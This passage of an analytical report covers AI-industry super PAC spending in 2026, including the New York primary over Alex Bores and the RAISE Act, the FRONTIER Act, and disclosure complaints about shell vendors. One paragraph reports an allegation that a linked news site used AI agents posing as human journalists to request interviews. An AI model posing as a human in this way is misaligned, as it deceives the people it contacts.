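Foushee's opposition is just as hard to attribute to her backers. She agreed with Carson, but also with the unions and her two co-chairs. Showing that Public First's support changed her mind would require evidence that she had been open to preempting state laws before the network spent money on her.

None of this rules out influence, because public positions show only a small part of what members of Congress do. A member who publicly opposes a draft can still help soften the next version in private. Members also choose which meetings to take, which amendments to fight for and which bills to ignore. An endorsement could affect any of these without changing a statement or a vote.

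### What research has found about money and Congress

The best-known experiment on this question, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), measured access to meetings. An advocacy group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members about a bill. All the members who would attend were campaign donors, but the group randomly varied whether its request described them as donors or only as local constituents. Any difference in the response therefore came from the description, not from who the members were.

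Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the office thought it was meeting donors. The member of Congress or the chief of staff took part in 12.5% of those cases, compared with 2.4% when the request mentioned only constituents.

The design is strong because chance decided which offices learned about the donations. Most studies of money in politics cannot separate the effect of a donation from donors' tendency to choose politicians who already agree with them. But the experiment involved one group and one bill, and it did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote. Even the donors usually did not get to meet with the member or the chief of staff.

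Evidence that contributions change votes is weaker. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, a 2003 paper by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes against the donors' interests. Party, ideology and the views of voters at home explained far more of how members voted.

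*Buying Time* (1990), by Richard Hall and Frank Wayman, helps to reconcile the two findings. It measured how hard members of three House committees worked on particular bills, counting activities such as offering amendments and taking part in negotiations. Money was linked to more effort from members who already sympathised with the donor. On this account, contributions mostly make existing allies more active.

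All three studies predate AI politics and deal mainly with donations to candidates, which super PACs cannot make. Candidates might feel less gratitude for independent advertising because they do not control it, or more because the sums are much larger. An endorsement without money, like Gottheimer's, is even further from what the studies measured.

Gottheimer's public opposition to the June draft is weak evidence of whether Leading the Future had better access to his office, or whether he worked harder on some parts of AI policy than he otherwise would have. His calendar, his staff's emails and drafts of the commission's proposals would be better evidence, but members of Congress do not have to publish these.

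### The FRONTIER Act and the end of the session

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July dropped much of the June draft but kept its core. It sorts frontier developers into tiers by size and puts the heaviest duties on the largest. It also lets the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

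The July bill also preempts state law more narrowly. The June draft would have overridden any state law specifically about developing AI models, while the July bill targets state laws that put new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. It preserves states' authority to protect consumers and minors, which had been among the critics' main concerns.

Peters said he had supported the draft "so we could develop a better bill", and credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it. By his account, objections to the draft led to real changes, including objections from critics who had said it was no basis for dialogue. The new bill also came close to what Anthropic, Public First's best-known donor, had called for two days earlier: outside checks on companies' safety claims and a government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's announcement came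 too late to have shaped the text, although the company could have lobbied for these ideas before then.

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. A smaller part of the original plan, Obernolte's separate bill to establish CAISI in law, moved faster. The Science Committee had already approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

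Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The White House preferred voluntary commitments, and on 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that included outside audits. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both events. It also reports that California created state systems that month for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, so any later federal law on audits would have more state law to override.

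A bill that has not passed both chambers expires when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they will decide which AI bills get a hearing in the new Congress. The commission's proposals will have a much better chance of reaching the floor than they had in June.

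Gottheimer had not joined the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors by early September. His most detailed known statement after the bill's introduction in July came on 4 August, when he called for mandatory federal rules on AI. That position fits the bill's approach better than the White House's, but it does not commit him to the bill or its narrower preemption.

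## The New York primary in which the networks opposed each other

On 23 June 2026, 19 days after the House draft came out, Democrats in Manhattan chose their nominee for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the laws the draft would override. Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million to defeat him, and the Public First network spent about $13.2 million to elect him. He lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, another state legislator who had supported the act.

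The seat was open because Rep. Jerry Nadler was retiring after more than three decades in Congress. The district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). The winner of the primary would therefore almost certainly win the seat.

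### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores is a former computer engineer who represents part of the East Side in the State Assembly. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025.

The bill's toughest provision barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting almost on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers would also have to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and keep test records detailed enough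 for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had first proposed a complete rewrite, and for a time the two sides seemed deadlocked. Legislative leaders then got her to accept a stronger version than she had offered, City & State (2025) reported. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

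| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
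| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

Without the ban, the amended text published by the New York State Senate requires a large developer to explain how it handles catastrophic risks, follow its own plan and not mislead the public about either. The law does not stop a developer that has met those duties from releasing a model it considers dangerous.

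Some parts of the law got stronger. It now counts a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured, half the original number, and it covers models that evade their developer's control. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. Otherwise the two states' requirements are now very similar.

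### Why Leading the Future still opposed him

Leading the Future opposed Bores's original bill but accepted the amended one, which left two states with nearly the same rules, closer to the uniform system the group says it wants. It kept campaigning against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the tougher version, according to CNBC. The group describes his views as extreme, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026).

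Bores entered the race in October 2025, and in November Leading the Future made him its first named target. Hochul had not yet signed any version of his bill, which the group still opposed. The attack may have been meant partly to influence her decision, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and she could have chosen to copy California's law for other reasons.

Bores also told NOTUS that in Congress he would seek further rules on AI development, chatbots and data centres. A group can accept a compromise in one state and still not want the legislator who asked for more to help write the national law.

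### Seven months of advertising

Think Big, the network's Democratic affiliate, spent nearly $120,000 on its first advertisement against Bores in December, according to a local news report copied on Longterm Wiki. In an early advertisement, Think Big warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation, as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reported. Think Big initially spent $326,000 on a second advertisement, about Bores's old job at Palantir.

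The spending had passed $2.4 million by 9 April, the day Shaw reported that Leading the Future had endorsed Gottheimer, and it reached $7.6 million shortly before the vote.

Public First started later. Around the beginning of February, it had not formally decided whom to support, though it mentioned Bores as the kind of candidate it liked, according to Wright, in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. By June, groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million on him. Some of that money came from personal donations by Anthropic's chief executive and staff.

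Two other billionaires joined in. Chris Larsen, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency and has invested in Anthropic, set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back to support Bores. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Lasher, who used to work for him.

| Source of the money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Against Bores | About $8.2 million |
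| Public First network | For Bores | About $13.2 million |
| Chris Larsen's super PAC | For Bores | $3.5 million pledged |
| Super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million |
| All outside groups | | Over $39 million |

Larsen probably spent more than he had pledged. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026), citing Politico, puts spending for Bores by Larsen's super PAC and the Anthropic-linked ones at around $18 million, which would make Larsen's share nearly $5 million.

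*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) is a misleading headline. The $27 million includes $19 million for Bores, some of it from groups outside the Public First network, and neither company ran the campaigns.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting and opposing Bores, out of $50.7 million on all congressional primaries. (The rounded figures in the table add up to slightly more.) Bores therefore accounted for 42% of their primary spending.

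### The Palantir advertisement

Little in the second advertisement suggested that it came from the AI industry. The narrator said that Bores was "running from his past, while ICE is in our communities" and that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Palantir supplies software to ICE, the federal immigration agency, whose operations in New York had angered many Democrats.

Bores says he quit Palantir during President Trump's first term over its work for ICE, and gave up millions of dollars by leaving. His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling statements in the advertisement "false and defamatory", but the super PAC did not back down. The narrator's line about "Bores' tech" suggests something more specific than that he once worked for a company with an ICE contract. If his account is right, the advertisement also leaves out the important fact that he resigned over that contract.

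Critics called the advertisement hypocritical because Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is one of Leading the Future's backers. Bores said the people behind the advertisement had "profited off of" the ICE contract and were using the money to attack him. The advertisement's small print named only Think Big.

The charge is fair, but Lonsdale's share of the funding was small. His company gave $250,000, about 0.3% of the network's reported donations, to American Mission, the affiliate for Republicans, not to Think Big. No current Palantir executives are among Leading the Future's donors, and Wright's article carries a correction on this point. The contradiction is clearer among the network's larger donors. Greg Brockman, for example, has also given millions to support Trump, whose administration runs ICE.

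Leading the Future also attacked Bores as Anthropic's candidate. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said that the company, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send him to Congress. Other candidates took up the attack. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, told Bores in a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Bores replied that the race was about "one ideology versus another". Brad Carson of Public First made a similar argument to the Associated Press, saying his side had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. No public filing confirms his claim. If the accusation means that Anthropic's support made Bores an advocate of regulation, it also gets the order of events wrong, because the legislature had passed his bill months before Public First existed.

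### The result

Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to City & State's count on election night. Schlossberg got 11%, the public health researcher Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking Trump, 6%.

In his concession speech, Bores said he had not entered the race "to make a point about AI" but that powerful people had wanted to make an example of him, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children.

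Lasher's record on AI is close to Bores's. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Before the vote, Carson called him "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way."

If so, it's hard to see why Public First spent $13.2 million, since the money could not have made much difference to how the district's next representative would vote on AI. Leading the Future's spending is also hard to explain, since it spent $8.2 million and got another supporter of the RAISE Act. Both networks' spending makes more sense if they were mainly trying to influence politicians elsewhere.

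### A warning to other legislators

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg the message was that politicians who push for AI regulation without the industry's input can expect Leading the Future to target them. Those who lead such a push, he said, can count on help from Public First.

Leading the Future attacked the legislator who had led the effort on the RAISE Act but left Lasher, a co-sponsor, alone. This supports the account above because it suggests that backing the bill was not enough to make someone a target. Other legislators could conclude that they can safely vote for an AI bill as long as they are not its lead sponsor.

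Polling gives politicians some reason to be careful about opposing the AI industry. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. A politician who takes on the industry may therefore face millions of dollars in hostile advertising over an issue few voters put first. On the day of the primary, Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* (2026) described an op-ed in which Bores claimed that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. The claim rests only on his word, and he had an obvious interest in making it.

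There is less evidence that anyone has backed down. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won his race for the Utah state Senate after defying White House pressure over his AI transparency bill and criticising AI super PACs. A month later, six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is tougher on developers than the White House wanted. But legislators who decided not to write a bill because of what happened to Bores would leave no public record, so a deterrent effect could exist but be very hard to find.

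Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Asked about it, Vlasto said only that the network would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours AI safety laws, took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. The network may also have had little reason to celebrate because of who won.

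### Publicity for Bores and his cause

Calvin argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "to within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Late polls showed him level with Lasher. According to Michigan Public's report, which NPR produced, the many advertisements and leaflets had also mostly made him better known.

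Bores did rise in the polls, but that does not show that voters rallied to him because they disliked AI money. Leading the Future targeted him within weeks of him entering the race, when most voters had not heard of him, so almost any serious campaign would have improved his numbers. He also had union endorsements and, by the end, around $18 million in supportive advertising. The attacks may have helped him indirectly, because Public First would probably not have spent so much on him if its rival had not attacked first.

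The precinct results offer a little support for the idea that the issue of AI won Bores votes. He carried most of Hell's Kitchen, on the West Side, even though Lasher represented the Upper West Side. *Voter data shows lower turnout, but pockets of engagement boosted insurgent candidates* (Hong, Wuthmann and Bergin, 2026) quotes John Mollenkopf, a political scientist at the City University of New York, who called the surrounding area "Google land" and said its young technology workers probably knew about Bores's background and the fight over AI money. But precinct totals cannot show why people voted as they did, and young professionals might have preferred him for other reasons.

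### Lasher's local support

The best-supported explanation for the result is that Lasher had the backing of Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg and came from the West Side of Manhattan, whose candidates usually beat those from the East Side. This explanation has little to do with AI. In 2022 Nadler, from the West Side, beat Carolyn Maloney, from the East Side, after redistricting put them in the same seat. A West Side candidate also beat an East Side one for Manhattan borough president in 2025. In West Side Spirit's *Will NY-12's Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026), the political consultant Hank Sheinkopf said that having several East Side candidates would probably help Lasher further by splitting the vote there.

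The early vote also seemed to favour Lasher. The day before the election, in *Predicting Every Block in New York City's Three Closest Congressional Races*, Lange analysed the 38,340 ballots already cast. The Upper West Side supplied 39% of them and the Upper East Side 29%, although their shares had been almost equal in the previous year's mayoral primary. The median early voter was 63. Lange thought this older electorate, with its ties to local clubs and synagogues, suited Lasher, and saw little evidence of the surge of younger voters that Bores needed.

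Election-day turnout fits that analysis. Hong and colleagues found that it was about 13 points lower than in 2025 across the district, but less than 5 points lower among voters over 75.

Lange, an experienced local analyst, predicted that Lasher would win by eight points, 45% to 37%. Lasher won by half that margin, so Bores could have received a late boost from the AI fight or from the money behind him.

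The four-point margin also means that any of several factors could have decided the race. Bores might have won without the $8.2 million in attacks, or lost badly without the $13.2 million in support. Bloomberg's $10 million also complicates the purely local explanation, because it funded the same kind of outside campaign that the AI networks were running. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking voters whether the advertisements changed their minds, which would be the most direct way to separate these effects.

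### Bores and Gottheimer

In the same spring, Leading the Future spent millions of dollars opposing Bores and almost nothing on its endorsement of Gottheimer, even though both Democrats wanted binding rules for AI companies.

Gottheimer and Bores differed much more in their political situations than in their positions on AI. Gottheimer was an incumbent with no primary opponent and a co-chair of the House Democratic AI commission. Attacking him would almost certainly have failed, and it would have annoyed a congressman the industry would still have to deal with in January. Bores was in a primary for an open seat, where most voters were still getting to know the candidates and attack ads had a better chance of working.

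Leading the Future also had less to lose by opposing Bores than by opposing Gottheimer. Molly White, who researches the technology industry's political spending, told NPR that "one fairly junior congressperson" was unlikely to have an enormous impact on AI regulation over the next couple of years. Bores was also a better example for a group that wanted to discourage state legislators from copying him, because he had already got a law passed, while Gottheimer's AI bills had not become law.

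Public First similarly adjusted its methods to each man. It spent $300,000 asking Gottheimer's constituents to press him on state laws and 44 times as much trying to get Bores elected.

When Leading the Future's endorsement of Gottheimer became public, he could see that Think Big had been attacking Bores for four months. His public statements show no sign that this made him more cautious. He opposed the House draft in June and was still calling for mandatory rules six weeks after Bores lost.

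## What the advertisements said and how the payments were reported

Think Big's advertisement about Bores and Palantir attacked him over immigration enforcement, not AI. Both networks often ran advertisements about other issues, starting with the year's first primaries, in Texas and North Carolina, where NBC News found that their early advertisements did not mention AI. In May an advertisement for Val Hoyle, the Oregon Democrat whom Leading the Future had just endorsed, praised her for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs, according to a Los Angeles Times article carried by ArcaMax.

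### Praise and criticism of Trump

The day before the election, the investigative journalism group Bellingcat published *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns for or against candidates. Its examples date from between 1 January and 23 October 2026 and come from Google's public library of political advertisements, which covers Google services such as YouTube.

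Koltai found that the two networks' advertisements often didn't mention AI. Some mentioned Trump, praising or criticising him depending on whose votes the sponsor wanted. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for the House, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, its sister committee American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future had supplied nearly all of both committees' money.

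The Public First network did the same thing within one state, Texas. Its committee for Republicans, Defending Our Values, supported Carlos De La Cruz with a Trump-friendly advertisement, while Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred with one that criticized Trump. None of the four advertisements mentioned AI.

Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) found that more than half of the broadcast television advertisements in House and Senate races had mentioned Trump by June. The AI networks differed from other advertisers because the same donors paid for messages both for and against him. A Utah Democrat who liked McAdams for resisting Trump would not have learned from the advertisement that its funders were also promoting a "MAGA warrior" in Texas.

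By April, Think Big had reported paying for cable and print advertisements, text messages and about $318,000 of direct mail, as well as online video. Koltai's analysis is good evidence of how the networks campaigned online, but it cannot show how often they mentioned AI in leaflets or on television.

### Why they left out AI

Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, whom Common Dreams quotes, thinks groups like Leading the Future avoid mentioning AI because the public dislikes it. He cites an NBC News poll in which 56% of people viewed AI negatively, and a Heatmap News poll in which Americans opposed data centres by 71% to 21%. He concludes that any message from the group "will almost certainly be dishonest".

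AI's unpopularity is a good explanation for Leading the Future's silence about it but a poor one for Public First's. If it were the whole reason, Public First should have talked about AI constantly, since most Americans say they want AI safety rules. Cooper's charge of dishonesty also goes too far, because McAdams may well have fought Trump's movement, and a sponsor can truthfully say so in an advertisement while hiding why it cares about the race.

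A simpler explanation for both networks is that few voters put AI near the top of their concerns, so election advertisements about Trump, drug prices or jobs win more votes. Public First Action's February advertisements in New Jersey did discuss AI because they were meant to press Gottheimer on a bill rather than to win votes.

By the autumn this explanation had become a little weaker. Matt Sledge wrote in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that some general election candidates were trying to look more pro-regulation on AI than their opponents, evidently because they thought the issue could win them votes.

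Nathan Leamer, who directs the pro-industry group Build American AI, told Politico in January that messages would work better if they emphasised how AI could revive American manufacturing or help consumers, according to a footnote in a complaint by Campaign Legal Center (2026). His advice was about how to discuss AI and gives no reason to avoid the subject. The super PACs Think Big and American Mission both say openly on their websites that they support candidates with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision".

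The candidates know what the sponsors want, even if voters do not. Leaving AI out of the advertisements therefore does little harm if a network's aim is to have allies in Congress, but it makes it harder for the network to claim afterwards that voters supported its position on AI.

### Following a dollar through each network

Greg Brockman's money is easy to trace at first. Leading the Future named him as a donor in its FEC report, and both it and Think Big reported the transfers between them. On 23 January 2026, Think Big paid $326,002 for cable, digital and print advertising, the same amount it first spent on the Palantir advertisement.

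Think Big's reports list Lantern Production Consultants as the company that received the payment, but they do not show who wrote, filmed or placed the advertisement, or how much Lantern kept.

Money given to Public First Action is harder to trace to its source, because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors. When it passes money to Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC's reports list the nonprofit as the source. An outsider can therefore follow the money from the nonprofit into the campaign for Bores, but cannot find out who gave it to the nonprofit.

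Some of the network's money moved more openly, through the Public First super PAC, which discloses its donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Koltai found that the committee had paid out $4.4 million, including $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values.

Citation Needed describes networks like these as moving money "in a way that obscures the original source". That fits Public First better than Leading the Future, whose transfers between super PACs can still be traced to named donors. The final recipients of Leading the Future's money are hard to identify.

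Even the public parts of the record are easy to misread. Koltai and Campaign Legal Center both put donations to Leading the Future's network at about $125 million instead of about $75 million, apparently because they counted the Andreessen Horowitz money twice.

### The complaint about the intermediary companies

Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint with the FEC on 5 May 2026. It accused Think Big and American Mission of using shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, to hide whom they were really paying.

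| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | Democrats | Republicans |
| Registered with the FEC | 15 October 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Main company it paid | Lantern Production Consultants | Summit Ridge Media Group |
| Company formed in Delaware | 30 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
| Company's address | A mail centre in Sparks, Nevada | A mail centre in Reno, Nevada |
| Paid to the company by late April 2026 | $6.5 million | $4.2 million |
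| Share of the super PAC's spending | 97% | 95% |

(The complaint gives American Mission's share as 94.4%, but that leaves out about $30,000 in overheads.)

Neither company had a website. Campaign Legal Center found no other federal committee that had paid either of them. Summit Ridge had one other known client, American Mission Florida, the state committee that Leading the Future funds.

The companies supposedly did an unusually wide range of work. Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, research, direct mail, text messages, consulting and several kinds of advertising. It paid about $600,000 for the polling alone. Campaigns usually hire specialists for these jobs, and a company a few months old is unlikely to do all of them itself. American Mission also reported paying Summit Ridge a $2,500 "bank fee", which looks more like an internal expense than a service.

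The complaint names Josh Vlasto in his role as Think Big's treasurer. He is responsible for the accuracy of its reports, and he also helps run the whole network as co-leader of Leading the Future.

The super PACs continued the practice after the complaint. In a notice to the FEC on 10 June, American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge another $220,617 for advertising and text messages supporting Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican. A second notice, on 25 July, listed a $56,452 payment to the company for work in Wyoming. By late October more than $30 million had gone through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's reporting for The Intercept. That was about three times the amount in the complaint.

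Leading the Future did not respond when The Intercept asked for comment. If the super PACs sent the FEC a formal reply, it will stay confidential until the case closes.

The Tech Oversight Project had made a similar accusation in April, saying that Leading the Future itself hid its communications and strategy consultants behind another company, Prusik Partners LLC. Any such payments were much smaller, since Leading the Future's running costs for the first quarter were about $352,000.

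### Whether the payments broke the rule

Federal law requires a super PAC to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. The dispute is over whether the super PAC must also list those whom the recipient pays in turn, such as a camera crew hired by its advertising agency.

A political committee usually does not have to report which suppliers its media company pays. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list them, because the media company was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. In later cases the FEC has had to decide when a middleman no longer qualifies for that treatment.

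| Case | The company in the middle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Stockman's campaign (1998) | A campaign official started it, and it worked largely for the campaign | The FEC found that the campaign should have listed the suppliers |
| Woody Jenkins's Senate campaign (2002) | A media company passed on payments to a phone-bank firm linked to the white supremacist David Duke | Settled as a knowing violation |
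| Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign (2017) | A consulting firm passed on payments to an Iowa state senator who supported her | Settled as a violation |
| Trump's 2020 campaign committees (2022) | Two firms tied to the campaign handled hundreds of millions of dollars | Dismissed after three commissioners voted against pursuing it |

Campaign Legal Center's case looks most like Stockman's. Lantern and Summit Ridge seem to have worked only for Leading the Future's network. They formed in the same state on the same day to serve two sister committees, which makes it hard to believe they are unrelated.

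The evidence does not show who owns and runs the two companies. Campaign Legal Center acknowledges that public records do not show whether either has its own officers or employees, but it infers that people from the network set them up. An investigator could check this quickly by asking for the contracts and bank records. By law, the FEC needs only "reason to believe" that a violation occurred to open an investigation.

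The super PACs could win even if that inference is right, as the Trump case shows. The three commissioners who voted to dismiss that case said a committee must report where money went after the first recipient only if that recipient is "merely a conduit" for it. On this reading, Lantern could be closely tied to Think Big and still be a proper vendor if it did real work, such as choosing and supervising the pollsters and advertising agencies. Campaign Legal Center (2022) sued over the dismissal, and the lawsuit was still pending when the group filed the new complaint.

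Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests two reasons the vendors might want to stay hidden. Working for the AI industry could bring them bad publicity, and consultants who serve one party can lose business if they help a network that also supports the other. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper presents them only as possibilities.

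The missing names matter most for detecting illegal coordination, which can happen when a campaign and a super PAC share a consultant. Reporters normally look for shared consultants by comparing the two sides' lists of payments, but they cannot do this if one list contains little more than Lantern or Summit Ridge. There is no evidence that the network coordinated with any candidate, but its reports would make such coordination hard to spot.

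### A commission without enough members

The FEC could not have acted on the complaint before the election. It has six seats and needs at least four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It fell below four in the spring of 2025, after two Republicans resigned and Trump fired the Democrat Ellen Weintraub. A third Republican then left to run for Congress, leaving only two commissioners, the Democrats Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

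The FEC's remaining staff kept publishing campaign finance reports and flagging missing data, so outsiders could see Lantern's and Summit Ridge's names throughout the campaign. But nobody at the FEC could order the super PACs to explain them. Campaign lawyers would have known that a group unsure whether its reporting was legal had little to fear from regulators before November.

The Senate was due to vote on 7 December 2026 on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Greenwood expected it to confirm them, which would bring the FEC back to four members. Any investigation would then need all four votes, two from each party. None of the commissioners who took the narrow view in the Trump case is still on the commission, so the outcome would depend largely on whether the new commissioners share that view.

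The complaint would also join a backlog of more than 300 cases. Roughly a third are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, and the FEC has an obvious reason to deal with those first. The earliest payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge date from December 2025, so the FEC could seek penalties for all the payments until December 2030.

### Build American AI's online campaigns

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, paid social media personalities to promote American AI and warn about China. WIRED journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed the campaign in May 2026 in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, after an agency called SM4 invited her to take part, offering $5,000 for a TikTok video.

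Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers, was one of those paid. In an Instagram video on 1 April, she said that AI "lets me focus on what matters most" and called for investment in American-made AI. She labelled the post as an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it.

The nonprofit also provided sample messages, which the Tech Oversight Project quotes from WIRED's article. One begins, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", and the speaker then worries that China might get personal data "from me and my kids". The script presents a paid message as a parent's own recent discovery. Viewers who see the word "advertisement" know that somebody paid for the message, but they would probably guess that it was a software company rather than a political group.

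Like other issue advertising, the videos did not have to appear in FEC reports, and their total cost is not public.

In June The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, linked the nonprofit Build American AI to a set of social media accounts that concealed their connection to it. One of them, @JonathanDoomer, posed as a critic of AI and posted pro-China opinions and memes promoting violence to stop the technology. Politico later described the account as a "strawman" for the arguments that Leading the Future thought its opponents were making.

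Build American AI responded that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy, which plays down their importance but doesn't deny the connection. Strahle at least appeared under her own name and told followers that someone had paid her. The Doomer account featured a made-up opponent whose views would discredit real opponents, most of whom want laws passed rather than violence.

In April, an investigation by Model Republic linked Leading the Future to a news website, The Wire by Acutus, and alleged that the site used AI agents posing as human journalists to request interviews. The site's articles closely matched the group's policy aims, but that alone would not prove that Leading the Future paid for or controlled the site.

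### Public First Action's donors

Public First Action calls for openness from AI developers but does not publish the names of its own donors. By the autumn it had given $24.3 million to its network's three super PACs: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First. That is more than six times the $3.9 million that named individuals gave to the Public First super PAC.

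If the group followed Anthropic's restriction on its gifts, all of the $24.3 million came from donors the group has not named. Anthropic is its only publicly known large donor. Voters in New York could look up who paid for the attacks on Bores, but could find only a nonprofit's name for most of the advertising that supported him.

Some of these donors may have good reasons to want privacy. The employees of rival AI companies whom Carson has mentioned might not want their employers to know they are funding a campaign for tighter regulation. The argument for privacy is weaker for someone who gives millions. Critics of Leading the Future ask what Andreessen and Horowitz stand to gain from lighter rules, and they can ask because the FEC publishes both names. A large donor to Public First Action might also have a financial interest, such as a stake in a competitor of the companies that stricter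 rules would burden, but outsiders can't ask about it without knowing who the donor is.

The secrecy is generally legal, but the reporting of payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge may not be. Federal law does forbid giving to a super PAC in someone else's name, so a donor could not legally use Public First Action just to disguise a gift to Jobs and Democracy. There is no public evidence that anyone did this, but proving or disproving it would require the nonprofit's records, and the FEC could not have opened an investigation to obtain them before the election.

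## How the backed candidates fared and why spending fell in the autumn

By early July 2026, both networks had won nearly every primary they entered. By CNBC's count, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, two were pending and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost, while Public First Action had lost only one of its 11 races, in which it backed Bores. The two groups had spent at least $44 million on House and Senate races by the end of June, $24 million from Leading the Future and $20 million from Public First Action.

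### Why the win rates say little

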